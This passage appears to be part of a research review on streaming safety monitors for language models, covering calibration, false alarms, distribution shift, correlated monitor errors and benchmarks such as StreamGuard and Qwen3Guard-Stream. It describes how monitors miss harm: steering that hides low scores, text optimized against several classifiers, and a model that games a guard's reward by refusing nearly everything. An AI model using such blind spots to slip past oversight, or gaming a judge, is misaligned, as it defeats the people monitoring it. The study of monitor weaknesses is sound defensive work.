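The argument above fails in several ways when a monitor uses a learned estimate, as it must. The estimate may be consistently too low or too high. Einbinder and colleagues found average gaps of 0.13 to 0.20 between their critic's predictions and the observed safety rates, across three datasets and four parts of the response. If every estimate were 0.15 too low, an alarm set at 0.2 would sound when the true value fell below 0.35. The limit on false alarms would rise from 1.3% to 2.8%, and only 65% of alarms would be guaranteed to be correct. An estimate that stays too high does more damage, because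 the alarm never sounds if the critic scores a harmful response at 0.5 to the end.

A value estimate can also stay nearly constant. *Hista and Numca* (2026) compared value critics from a common form of reinforcement learning for language models with values measured from many rollouts. The critics' estimates regularly degenerated to a simple baseline that gave no useful guidance. An estimate from such a critic might not fall even when the true value collapses.

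Random fluctuation causes the opposite problem, false alarms, because a monitor that checks at every token has many chances to raise one. By Gao's arithmetic, if the checks are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40% after ten checks and 64% after twenty.

Noise and bias affect level alarms and drop alarms differently. Suppose the true value stays at 0.7 for 200 tokens, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. An alarm that sounds when the estimate falls below 0.2 would need an error of five standard deviations, so it almost never sounds. But an alarm for a drop of 0.3 between neighbouring tokens sounds more than three times on average. If the estimates are instead steady but 0.55 too low, the level alarm sounds at once and the drop alarm stays silent. A level alarm therefore suits a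 noisy critic whose average is right, while a drop alarm suits a critic with a constant bias on some topic.

For true values, the expected sum of squared changes over a response is p(1 − p), where p is the prompt's safety rate, however long the response is. For the prompt with a 95% safety rate, this is 0.0475. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 would add about 1.0 over 200 tokens, roughly twenty times as much, so most visible drops would be noise. Einbinder and colleagues discourage such jumps by penalizing the squared difference between neighbouring tokens' scores in training. This steadies the estimate but may also soften a real sudden drop.

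An alarm for slow decline can reduce noise by comparing averages over longer stretches of text. In the example with errors of 0.1, the difference between the averages of two separate blocks of 20 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.03, so a decline of 0.3 would be easy to detect. The alarm comes later, though, because the monitor has to wait for enough low scores.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, accumulate evidence in a related way for agents that work through many steps. Simple learned rules flag suspicious steps, such as a repeated action that fails again. Each step then multiplies the evidence by

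e^(λX) / (1 − p₀ + p₀·e^λ)

where X is 1 for a flagged step and 0 otherwise, p₀ is a reference rate of flags for runs that need no help, and λ sets the stake. With p₀ = 0.1 and λ = 1, a flagged step multiplies the evidence by 2.3 and an unflagged one by 0.85. If the alarm sounds at 20, one flag has little effect, but four in a row are enough. On a set of programming tasks, the method saved 34% of an agent's tokens and interrupted 13.6% of the runs that didn't need it.

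### Calibrating on safe responses

Conformal calibration restores control of the false-alarm rate without assuming that the estimates are accurate. Einbinder and colleagues take base-model responses that are known to be safe and were not used in training, and record the lowest estimate at any token in each response. They then set the threshold so that only a chosen share of these minimums fall below it.

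With 999 safe responses and a 5% target, the threshold is the 50th-lowest minimum. If a new safe response comes from the same source, its minimum is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it falls below the threshold at most 5% of the time. Because the minimum is taken over the whole response, this limit holds even though the filter checks each response repeatedly. In tests by Einbinder and colleagues, the share of safe responses that the filter disturbed closely followed the target.

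The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so one unlucky set can give a threshold that is too high. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate stays below 5% needs at least 59 independent safe cases, according to Gao. For a 1% rate, the same formula gives 299. Even with enough cases, calibration restores the limit on false alarms but doesn't ensure that every unsafe response sets off the alarm. A critic that returned random numbers would pass the calibration and detect about 5% of unsafe responses.

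Calibrating the individual scores is not enough. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) compared several alarms on agents answering questions from the HotpotQA dataset, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%.

| Alarm | Successful runs interrupted | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio S, with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
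| Level alarm with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| Estimated ratio S, with a calibrated threshold | 31% | 78% |

Adjusting the scores to match observed success rates did not reliably keep false alarms within the limit either. The last method in the table learns S from the whole history of scores. Sadhuka and colleagues prove that the exact ratio accumulates evidence against a failing run faster, on average, than any other process of this type. With true values, S depends only on the present value, so this method would reduce to a level alarm, but with estimates, earlier scores can contain information that the latest one lacks. Part of the difference between 36% and 78% may be because the calibrated level alarm sounded less often than the limit allowed.

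In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) found a smaller advantage from using history. They tested one calibrated threshold on mathematics solutions and harmful conversations. False alarms stayed within the target, and the alarm flagged the incorrect solutions it caught about halfway through on average. Sadhuka and colleagues' methods often caught more mistakes in mathematics but raised the alarm later. Schirmer and colleagues note that their alarm is only as good as its score, and that it ignores how scores normally change over a response.

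### When the prompts change

Conformal calibration requires new safe responses to resemble the calibration responses statistically. If users ask different questions, the false-alarm rate can rise. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the limit as

false-alarm rate ≤ α + ε

where α is the target and ε the total variation distance between the old and new safe cases. It is a simple case of a more general result in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022). With a 5% target and a distance of 0.2, up to 25% of safe responses could trigger an alarm. The formula describes the worst case, and a change in prompts might even lower the rate.

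Measured false-alarm rates can be well above the rate a threshold was set to give. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on curated prompts. One detector then flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model. In Gao's tests on agents, thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave 18.7% to 20.0%. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a check that raised no alarms on 192 calibration replies from each of two models. After the request templates and source formats changed, it flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other.

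These detectors use prompts, activations or similarities between texts rather than value estimates, but their thresholds depend on the same assumption. The problem also appears with robots. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a standard conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in 57–71% of runs on familiar tasks and in at most 21% of runs on unfamiliar ones.

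The most direct repair is to recalibrate on recent, safe responses to real users' prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues found that this improved control of false alarms but also revealed that the detectors missed a large share of some kinds of attack. Another repair gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new prompts. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that this failed without warning for three of four safety classifiers. The model that estimated the weights separated old prompts from new ones perfectly, so it gave every calibration example the same minimum weight, and the reweighting had no effect. Reducing the data to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights helped on the one type of change for which Leong measured the result.

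### One critic to steer and to watch

Steering changes the distribution of the text, so the true value defined by the base model is no longer a martingale and drifts upwards by design. In the sleeping-tablet example, the filter raised the expected value after the next token from 0.715 to 0.89. The steered model's own chance of a safe ending is a martingale, but the critic learned from the base model's rollouts, so it does not estimate that chance.

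The calibration also applies to the base model's responses. The calibrated rate correctly predicts how often the filter will disturb a safe response, because the text is the base model's own until the filter first rejects a token. After that, the rate no longer describes how often the filter would raise a false alarm.

Using the same critic to steer and to monitor creates a more basic problem. The filter accepts a token only if the estimate is at least c, so an alarm set at c or lower will not go off as long as the filter finds an acceptable token. The estimate can still drop from 0.95 to 0.8, but steering removes the low scores that would have given the clearest warning. Beam search has a similar effect because it drops low-scoring prefixes. A steady, high score in the finished text shows that the steering worked as intended, but gives little independent evidence that the text is safe.

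The filter's rejections still provide some warning. An operator can record how many tokens the critic rejected and how often the program found no acceptable candidate. A response produced after 200 rejections probably deserves more attention than one produced after none, even if their final scores are identical. But these records depend on the same critic, so they don't reveal harm that it fails to detect.

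### What a second monitor can add

Suppose the base model would write 10,000 responses, of which 500 are harmful. The steering critic scores 450 of the harmful ones as unsafe and the other 50 as safe. Assume, generously, that steering turns all 450 into safe responses. The number of harmful responses falls by 90%, but the critic would catch none of the remaining 50 if it were also used as a monitor, because it scores them all as safe.

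A second monitor that also catches 90% of harmful responses from the base model won't necessarily catch 90% of these. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models miss the same case. If their miss rates are m₁ and m₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

P(both miss) = m₁·m₂ + ρ · √( m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂) )

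With both miss rates at 10%, the result depends heavily on the correlation.

| Correlation between errors | Caught by the second monitor | Harmful responses left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 of 50 | 5 |
| 0.28 | 32 of 50 | 18 |
| 1 | 0 of 50 | 50 |

These counts come from a calculation, not an experiment, and they leave out some of the difficulty. New text written under the filter may contain further harm that the critic overrates, as with the petrol-bomb reply. A search for high scores also favours the most overrated responses, which may be especially hard for a similar monitor to recognize.

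The correlation of 0.28 comes from Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters on five sets of true and false claims. When the models judged the claims in text, the errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.25. When simple classifiers judged the claims from the models' activations instead, the correlation was 0.28. Two classifiers wrongly accepted the same false claim 9.1% of the time, compared with 13.3% for two models judging in text, but only because each classifier was more accurate.

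Choosing models from different developers helped little. With one type of classifier, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A second monitor's accuracy therefore matters as well as its origin. The test used fixed factual claims, and Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's writing. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable.

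Leong's experiments with deliberate attacks are closer to steering, because an algorithm optimized the text against one classifier. Llama Guard, a second classifier, still flagged 37 of the 49 harmful inputs that the attacked classifier scored as safe. When the attack targeted two related classifiers at once, both scored the input as safe for 11 of 20 prompts. An operator who keeps adjusting the steering until the second monitor stops raising alarms could accidentally optimize the text against both models in a similar way, and the remaining harm would increasingly be harm that both models miss.

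## How well monitors predict harmful continuations

A monitor that reads an unfinished response can detect harm already in the text or forecast how likely harm is to follow, and only the forecast is a value estimate. Given the earlier fragment "To build a bomb, first you must", a detector should not flag anything, but a forecaster should report a high probability of harm. Published monitors do well on standard tests, but many of these monitors are detectors, and few of the test responses turn harmful late enough for a forecast to matter.

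### Labels for detection and for forecasting

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard-Stream, an open monitor that classifies each token as safe, unsafe or controversial. To label the training data, its developers sampled continuations of each prefix from several models. They marked a prefix as unsafe only if at least 85% of its continuations were unsafe or controversial and a large language model also judged the prefix itself unsafe, regardless of what might follow. They added the second condition because harmless prefixes can have many unsafe continuations. A monitor meant to predict harm should flag those prefixes, so the second condition makes the labels suitable for detecting harm already in the text rather than predicting it.

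Kavumba and colleagues kept such cases when they trained StreamGuard. Its target for a prefix is the average harm score of the 16 sampled continuations. If 90% of the continuations are fully harmful but the text so far is innocent, the target is about 0.9, whereas Qwen3Guard-Stream's label is "safe". Training minimizes the cross-entropy

loss = −[ h · ln ĥ + (1 − h) · ln(1 − ĥ) ]

where h is the target and ĥ the monitor's estimate. For a target of 0.25, the loss is 0.56 if the estimate is also 0.25, 0.69 if it is 0.5 and 0.79 if it is 0.05. Like squared error, this loss is lowest when the estimate equals the average outcome. At the last token, the target is the dataset's own label for the whole response, 1 or 0.

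A version of Qwen3Guard scored the continuations, so any harm it fails to recognize lowers StreamGuard's targets too.

### StreamGuard against Qwen3Guard-Stream

Kavumba and colleagues compared the two monitors on 813 unsafe responses in which human annotators had marked the first harmful sentence. An alarm counted as on time if it sounded before that sentence ended. They measured false positives separately, on harmless replies worded like unsafe requests. The last two rows of the table show StreamGuard trained on the highest or lowest of the continuations' harm scores instead of the average.

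| Monitor | On time | Late | Missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, 8 billion parameters | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, 3 billion | 92.4% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4 billion | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| StreamGuard, 8 billion, highest score | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, 8 billion, lowest score | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

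At the largest size, StreamGuard missed about 40 responses and Qwen3Guard-Stream missed about 64, and their false positive rates were almost the same. At the middle size, StreamGuard again missed fewer responses but had more false positives.

This test provides little evidence about early warning. The first sentence is the harmful one in 91% of the examples, so only about 73 responses contain a harmless sentence before the harm. An alarm on the last word of the harmful sentence still counts as on time. Every response in the set is unsafe, so a monitor that always sounded at the first word would be on time in all of them. The benchmark's creators also removed responses with inconsistent annotations, probably including many unclear cases. The two monitors differ in base model and training data as well as in their labels, so we can't be sure that forecasting explains the difference in their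 results.

The source of the continuations mattered more than the choice of monitor. StreamGuard was on time in 93.8% of cases, with 5.2% false positives, when Llama 3 8B alone wrote the continuations, and in 85.9%, with 4.4% false positives, when Qwen2.5 7B alone wrote them. This fits the definition of a value, which depends on the model that finishes the response. If an operator's model turned harmful more often than the models that wrote the continuations, the estimates of harm would be too low.

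Harm that appears late in a response is harder to catch. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* says that Qwen3Guard-Stream detected unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 66.8% of cases when responses included a model's reasoning before its answer. For answers alone, its first alarm fell inside the sentence marked as unsafe almost 86% of the time. The two measures differ, but the report describes reasoning, which is long and informal, as significantly more challenging.

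### How much the prompt gives away

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a streaming content monitor on FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompts and responses. A language model labelled each sentence, and the researchers then marked every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful, so even "kitchen" would be marked harmful if it appeared in one. The monitor also learns to judge whole responses, and training penalizes it if it calls a response harmful but finds no harmful token in it.

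The monitor stops a response after flagging k tokens. As k rises from 1 to 10, the share of alarms that are correct rises from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful responses caught falls from about 99% to 91%. The 7-billion-parameter version, trained on unfinished text, reached a macro F1 (the average of its F1 scores on harmful and harmless responses) of 0.97. A model of the same size trained on complete responses reached only 0.79 on unfinished ones, because it flagged 37% of the harmless responses.

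On average, the monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens. It has to check harmless responses to the end, since harm might still follow. The early stops don't show that the monitor can predict harm, because many of its alarms probably came after the harm had begun. Harmful responses in the dataset average 21 sentences, of which 46% are harmful, and the harmful words are spread fairly evenly. If each sentence had an independent 46% chance of being harmful, at least one of the first three would be harmful 84% of the time.

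The prompts make the task even easier. Nearly 99% of the harmful responses in the dataset answer a harmful prompt, compared with 37% of the harmless ones. Flagging every response to a harmful prompt, without reading the responses, would give a macro F1 of about 0.78. The streaming content monitor does far better, so it must be using the response as well. StreamGuard could also learn a lot from prompts. Kavumba and colleagues sampled continuations only for unsafe prompts, because all the unsafe responses in their training data came from those prompts.

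Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured how much the prompt contributes. They fine-tuned five existing safety classifiers on complete responses from seven open models, then tested them on the first part of each response. The main measure was the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for a perfect ranking. Random guessing would score about 0.036, because 3.6% of the test responses were harmful.

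After 30% of a response, the classifiers reached roughly 85–95% of their full-response AUPRC. Four of the five already reached 55–72% of it from the prompt alone. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, had an AUPRC of only 0.05 from the prompt alone, but about 0.78 after 30% of the response and 0.885 at the end, so the opening of a response can be very informative. Because the labels don't mark where harm begins, these results mix detecting harm already present with forecasting harm to come.

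The prompt alone doesn't determine whether a reply will be harmful, because models respond to the same prompt differently. Of the 509 prompts that led at least one of the seven models to reply harmfully, only 18 did so for all seven. *ForeSight* (2026) reports that a classifier was more accurate when it read a model's internal state at the first generated token than at the end of the prompt. This may be because the first word often shows whether the model is refusing. The same classifier still worked at later tokens, but its accuracy declined for Qwen3-8B.

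Given complete responses, Mishra and colleagues' best classifier caught 88% of the harmful ones, and 75% of its alarms were correct. At the same rate of harm, 10,000 responses would include 356 harmful ones. The classifier would catch about 312 of them and wrongly flag about 105 safe responses. A monitor that checks the text at several points would probably raise more false alarms. Mishra and colleagues didn't run a monitor that stops responses, so they have no figures for interrupted safe responses.

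Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, labelled all the responses in this study. In a sample of 1,050, its labels matched one human annotator's 95% of the time and the other's 93%, about as often as the annotators' labels matched each other (93%). But one annotator marked 103 responses as harmful and the other 161, so a monitor's measured accuracy depends partly on whose judgment of harm the labels follow.

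### Reading the model's internal state

*AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor trained to make a short-range forecast. A training prefix counts as positive if harmful text begins within a fixed number of tokens. These labels come from FineHarm, so they carry over any mistakes in its machine labelling. The monitor reads the hidden states that the base model calculates anyway, and combines three scores:

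risk = hazard − α · support + β · drift

Hazard is the forecast. Support measures signs that the reply is cautious or calming, which prevents alarms on emotional but appropriate answers. Drift measures how far the hidden state has moved since the prompt in a direction typical of unsafe replies. The weights α and β are positive constants. The alarm sounds when a running average of the risk reaches a threshold.

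Because AERIC needs no second language model, it increased response time by only 2.34%, compared with 79.40% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream. It was also somewhat better at ranking responses with subtle harm, though the confidence intervals overlap on both datasets tested. With Qwen3-8B as the base model, AERIC scored an unsafe response higher than a safe one 71% of the time on dialogues and 86% on advice, against 68% and 82% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. These scores come from the end of each response, so they measure how well the monitor recognizes harm rather than how well it forecasts it. On advice, the forecast alone reached only 69%, and adding the support score raised this to 84%.

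A second test measured how early each monitor raised an alarm. Qwen3-8B answered 320 harmful requests. AERIC raised an alarm within 64 tokens on 64% of them, compared with 11% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. On 57.5% of the requests, AERIC raised an alarm within eight tokens. The reply has barely begun by then, so the prompt probably caused many of the alarms.

The test counted alarms without checking whether the replies were harmful. If the model was about to refuse, AERIC's alarm was false and Qwen3Guard-Stream was correct not to raise one. AERIC's threshold allowed alarms on up to 10% of safe calibration examples, while Qwen3Guard-Stream used its standard settings.

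### Classifiers on live traffic

Anthropic uses streaming classifiers to stop its Claude models from giving out dangerous information, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. In the first version, one classifier read the prompt and another scored the reply token by token, stopping it when the score crossed a threshold. *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that surveys such systems, reports that this version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. Kavumba and colleagues describe the output classifier as trained on partial replies that were each given the label of the finished reply. This trains it to predict whether a partial reply will end up harmful, using only one sampled continuation per prefix.

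Average refusal rates can hide large differences between subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports false positives on 1.50% of one set of chemistry questions and 26.05% of a harder set. Chemists asking legitimate technical questions might therefore see far more refusals than the average user.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A probe, a simple linear classifier that reads Claude's internal activations, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, a system of the older design refused 0.073% of queries, so by that measure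 the new system improves more on computation, needing only 3.5% as much as the old one.

Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe not to forecast harm. If two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe's estimated probability of harm for the opening towards 0.5. That is the correct forecast when both endings are equally common, but the researchers treated it as an error because the opening itself is harmless. They therefore weighted the loss at each token in proportion to e^z, where z is the probe's average log-odds of harm over the last 16 tokens.

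At log-odds of −3, the probe gives harm a probability of about 5%, and at +3 about 95%. The second position gets about 403 (e⁶) times the weight of the first. The probe can therefore score a harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty, provided it detects the harm once it appears. A confident false alarm gets a high weight. This weighting is sensible for a product, because stopping every reply at the shared opening would interrupt one harmless reply for each harmful one. It also means that the system's low refusal rate is evidence about how well the probe detects harm already in the text, not how well it predicts later harm.

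The published tests don't show how early in a reply the classifiers flag harmful text. The researchers counted a recorded jailbreak attempt as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point in the reply, so harmful text could already have appeared.

### Alarms for levels and for drops

These monitors all use alarm rules based on score levels or on counts. Since each monitor produces a new score as the text grows, the rules could have been based on sudden drops in safety instead.

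| Monitor | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| StreamGuard | Two estimates in a row above 0.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Two tokens in a row classified as unsafe or controversial |
| Streaming content monitor | A set number of tokens classified as harmful |
| AERIC | A running average that reaches a threshold |
| Anthropic's probe | A running average above a threshold, which calls in the second classifier |

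StreamGuard would not raise an alarm if its estimate of harm jumped from 0.05 to 0.45 and stayed there. If estimates were exact, their current level would be the right basis for deciding whether to stop, but with learned estimates, how much the estimate has worsened might also be informative. Applying a level-based rule and a change-based rule to the same recorded scores, with thresholds that give the same rate of false alarms, could test this.

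Running averages also make sudden changes harder to see. AERIC gives the newest token a weight of 0.3, so if the raw risk jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the average is 0.3 after one token, 0.51 after two and 0.66 after three. This prevents alarms caused by a single odd score but slightly delays alarms for real increases in risk.

AERIC's drift score comes closest to measuring change, but it tracks how far the model's state has moved since the prompt, not whether the value has just fallen. Adding the score raised the share of correctly ranked pairs by about 1.5 percentage points on both the dialogues and the advice.

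*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested whether falling scores warn of failure, although the failures were lost accuracy rather than harm. In 100-turn conversations with GPT-4o-mini, a score for the consistency of the replies fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but slowly and long after most of the accuracy was gone. It even rose between turns 6 and 15. The failing model's replies had become more alike while remaining coherent, so an alarm triggered by a falling score would have missed the failure. A value estimate might do better, since the scores in this test measured surface quality and were not trained to predict outcomes.

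### Forecasting conversations and actions

Forecasting matters more when harm builds up over many steps. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarize customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent searches the customer database, saves the results to a file and sends them out. Each step looks routine, but together they leak private data.

*SafetyDrift* predicts such violations with an absorbing Markov chain, a model in which a process moves between states at random until it reaches one it can't leave. Suppose an agent has read customer records. At each step it leaks them with probability 0.2, finishes safely with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays in the same state. The chance of a leak is 20% at the next step, 30% within two steps and 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 40% in the end. The 40% is one minus the true value of the agent's position. A monitor that predicts only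 the next step would report 20%, half the eventual risk.

Predictions about agents are less accurate early in a run. *JANUS* (2026) tested a guard on partial and full agent runs. Averaged over three benchmarks, attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time when the guard saw the first quarter of a run, 17.5% when it saw half, 12.1% when it saw three quarters and 7.2% when it saw the full run. The first quarter was least informative on a benchmark of planning risks, which often depend on later events. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) asks models to predict from an agent's early actions whether it will eventually do something unethical. People did fairly well, but the task was difficult even for strong models.

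*Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) reports a system that anticipated 88.3% of violations in conversations by tracking how risk changed from turn to turn, rather than from token to token. To judge its usefulness, an operator would also need to know how often it raises an alarm in harmless conversations.

A good forecast helps only if the agent acts on it properly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, gave seven language models predictions about the consequences of their actions in two test environments. Relying more heavily on the predictions didn't consistently make the agents safer, sometimes reduced the number of completed tasks, and greatly increased computation. Safety predictions were also much less reliable over longer horizons than short ones.

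Companies already monitor agents at scale. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI checks all tool-using activity of its Astra model in external use for signs of misalignment, which takes significant computing power.

### Text that a critic has shaped

StreamGuard, AERIC, the classifiers of Mishra and colleagues, and the streaming content monitor were all tested on ordinary output from language models. *AERIC* lists other decoding strategies among the conditions its results don't cover. Steering could make harmful continuations harder to predict by removing the suspicious openings that provide much of the early signal. The petrol-bomb reply that got through value-filtered decoding began with a warning, so a monitor that relies heavily on the first sentence might have scored it as safe.

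The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a related experiment that used training instead of steering. The developers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the verdicts of a non-streaming Qwen3Guard as its only reward. The model got safe verdicts from the guard by refusing almost everything. On test prompts, about 90% of which were harmful, its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%, and two other judges rated at least 99.7% of its replies as safe.

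The developers then changed the reward to favour helpful replies and penalize refusals, and the refusal rate fell to 5.3%. One judge now rated 98.1% of the replies as safe, but the other rated only 86.5% as safe. An operator who used only the first judge as a monitor would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

Some systems already combine monitoring with steering. Mishra and colleagues' CARE uses Qwen3Guard-Stream to find unsafe text, then rolls the response back and changes how the model continues. Cunningham and colleagues suggest feeding their classifiers' signals directly into sampling, in which case the operator would need a second monitor. In their tests on jailbreak attempts, the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than the scores of two separate classifiers. A probe and a separate classifier may therefore make a useful pair, but the researchers didn't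 measure this on steered text.
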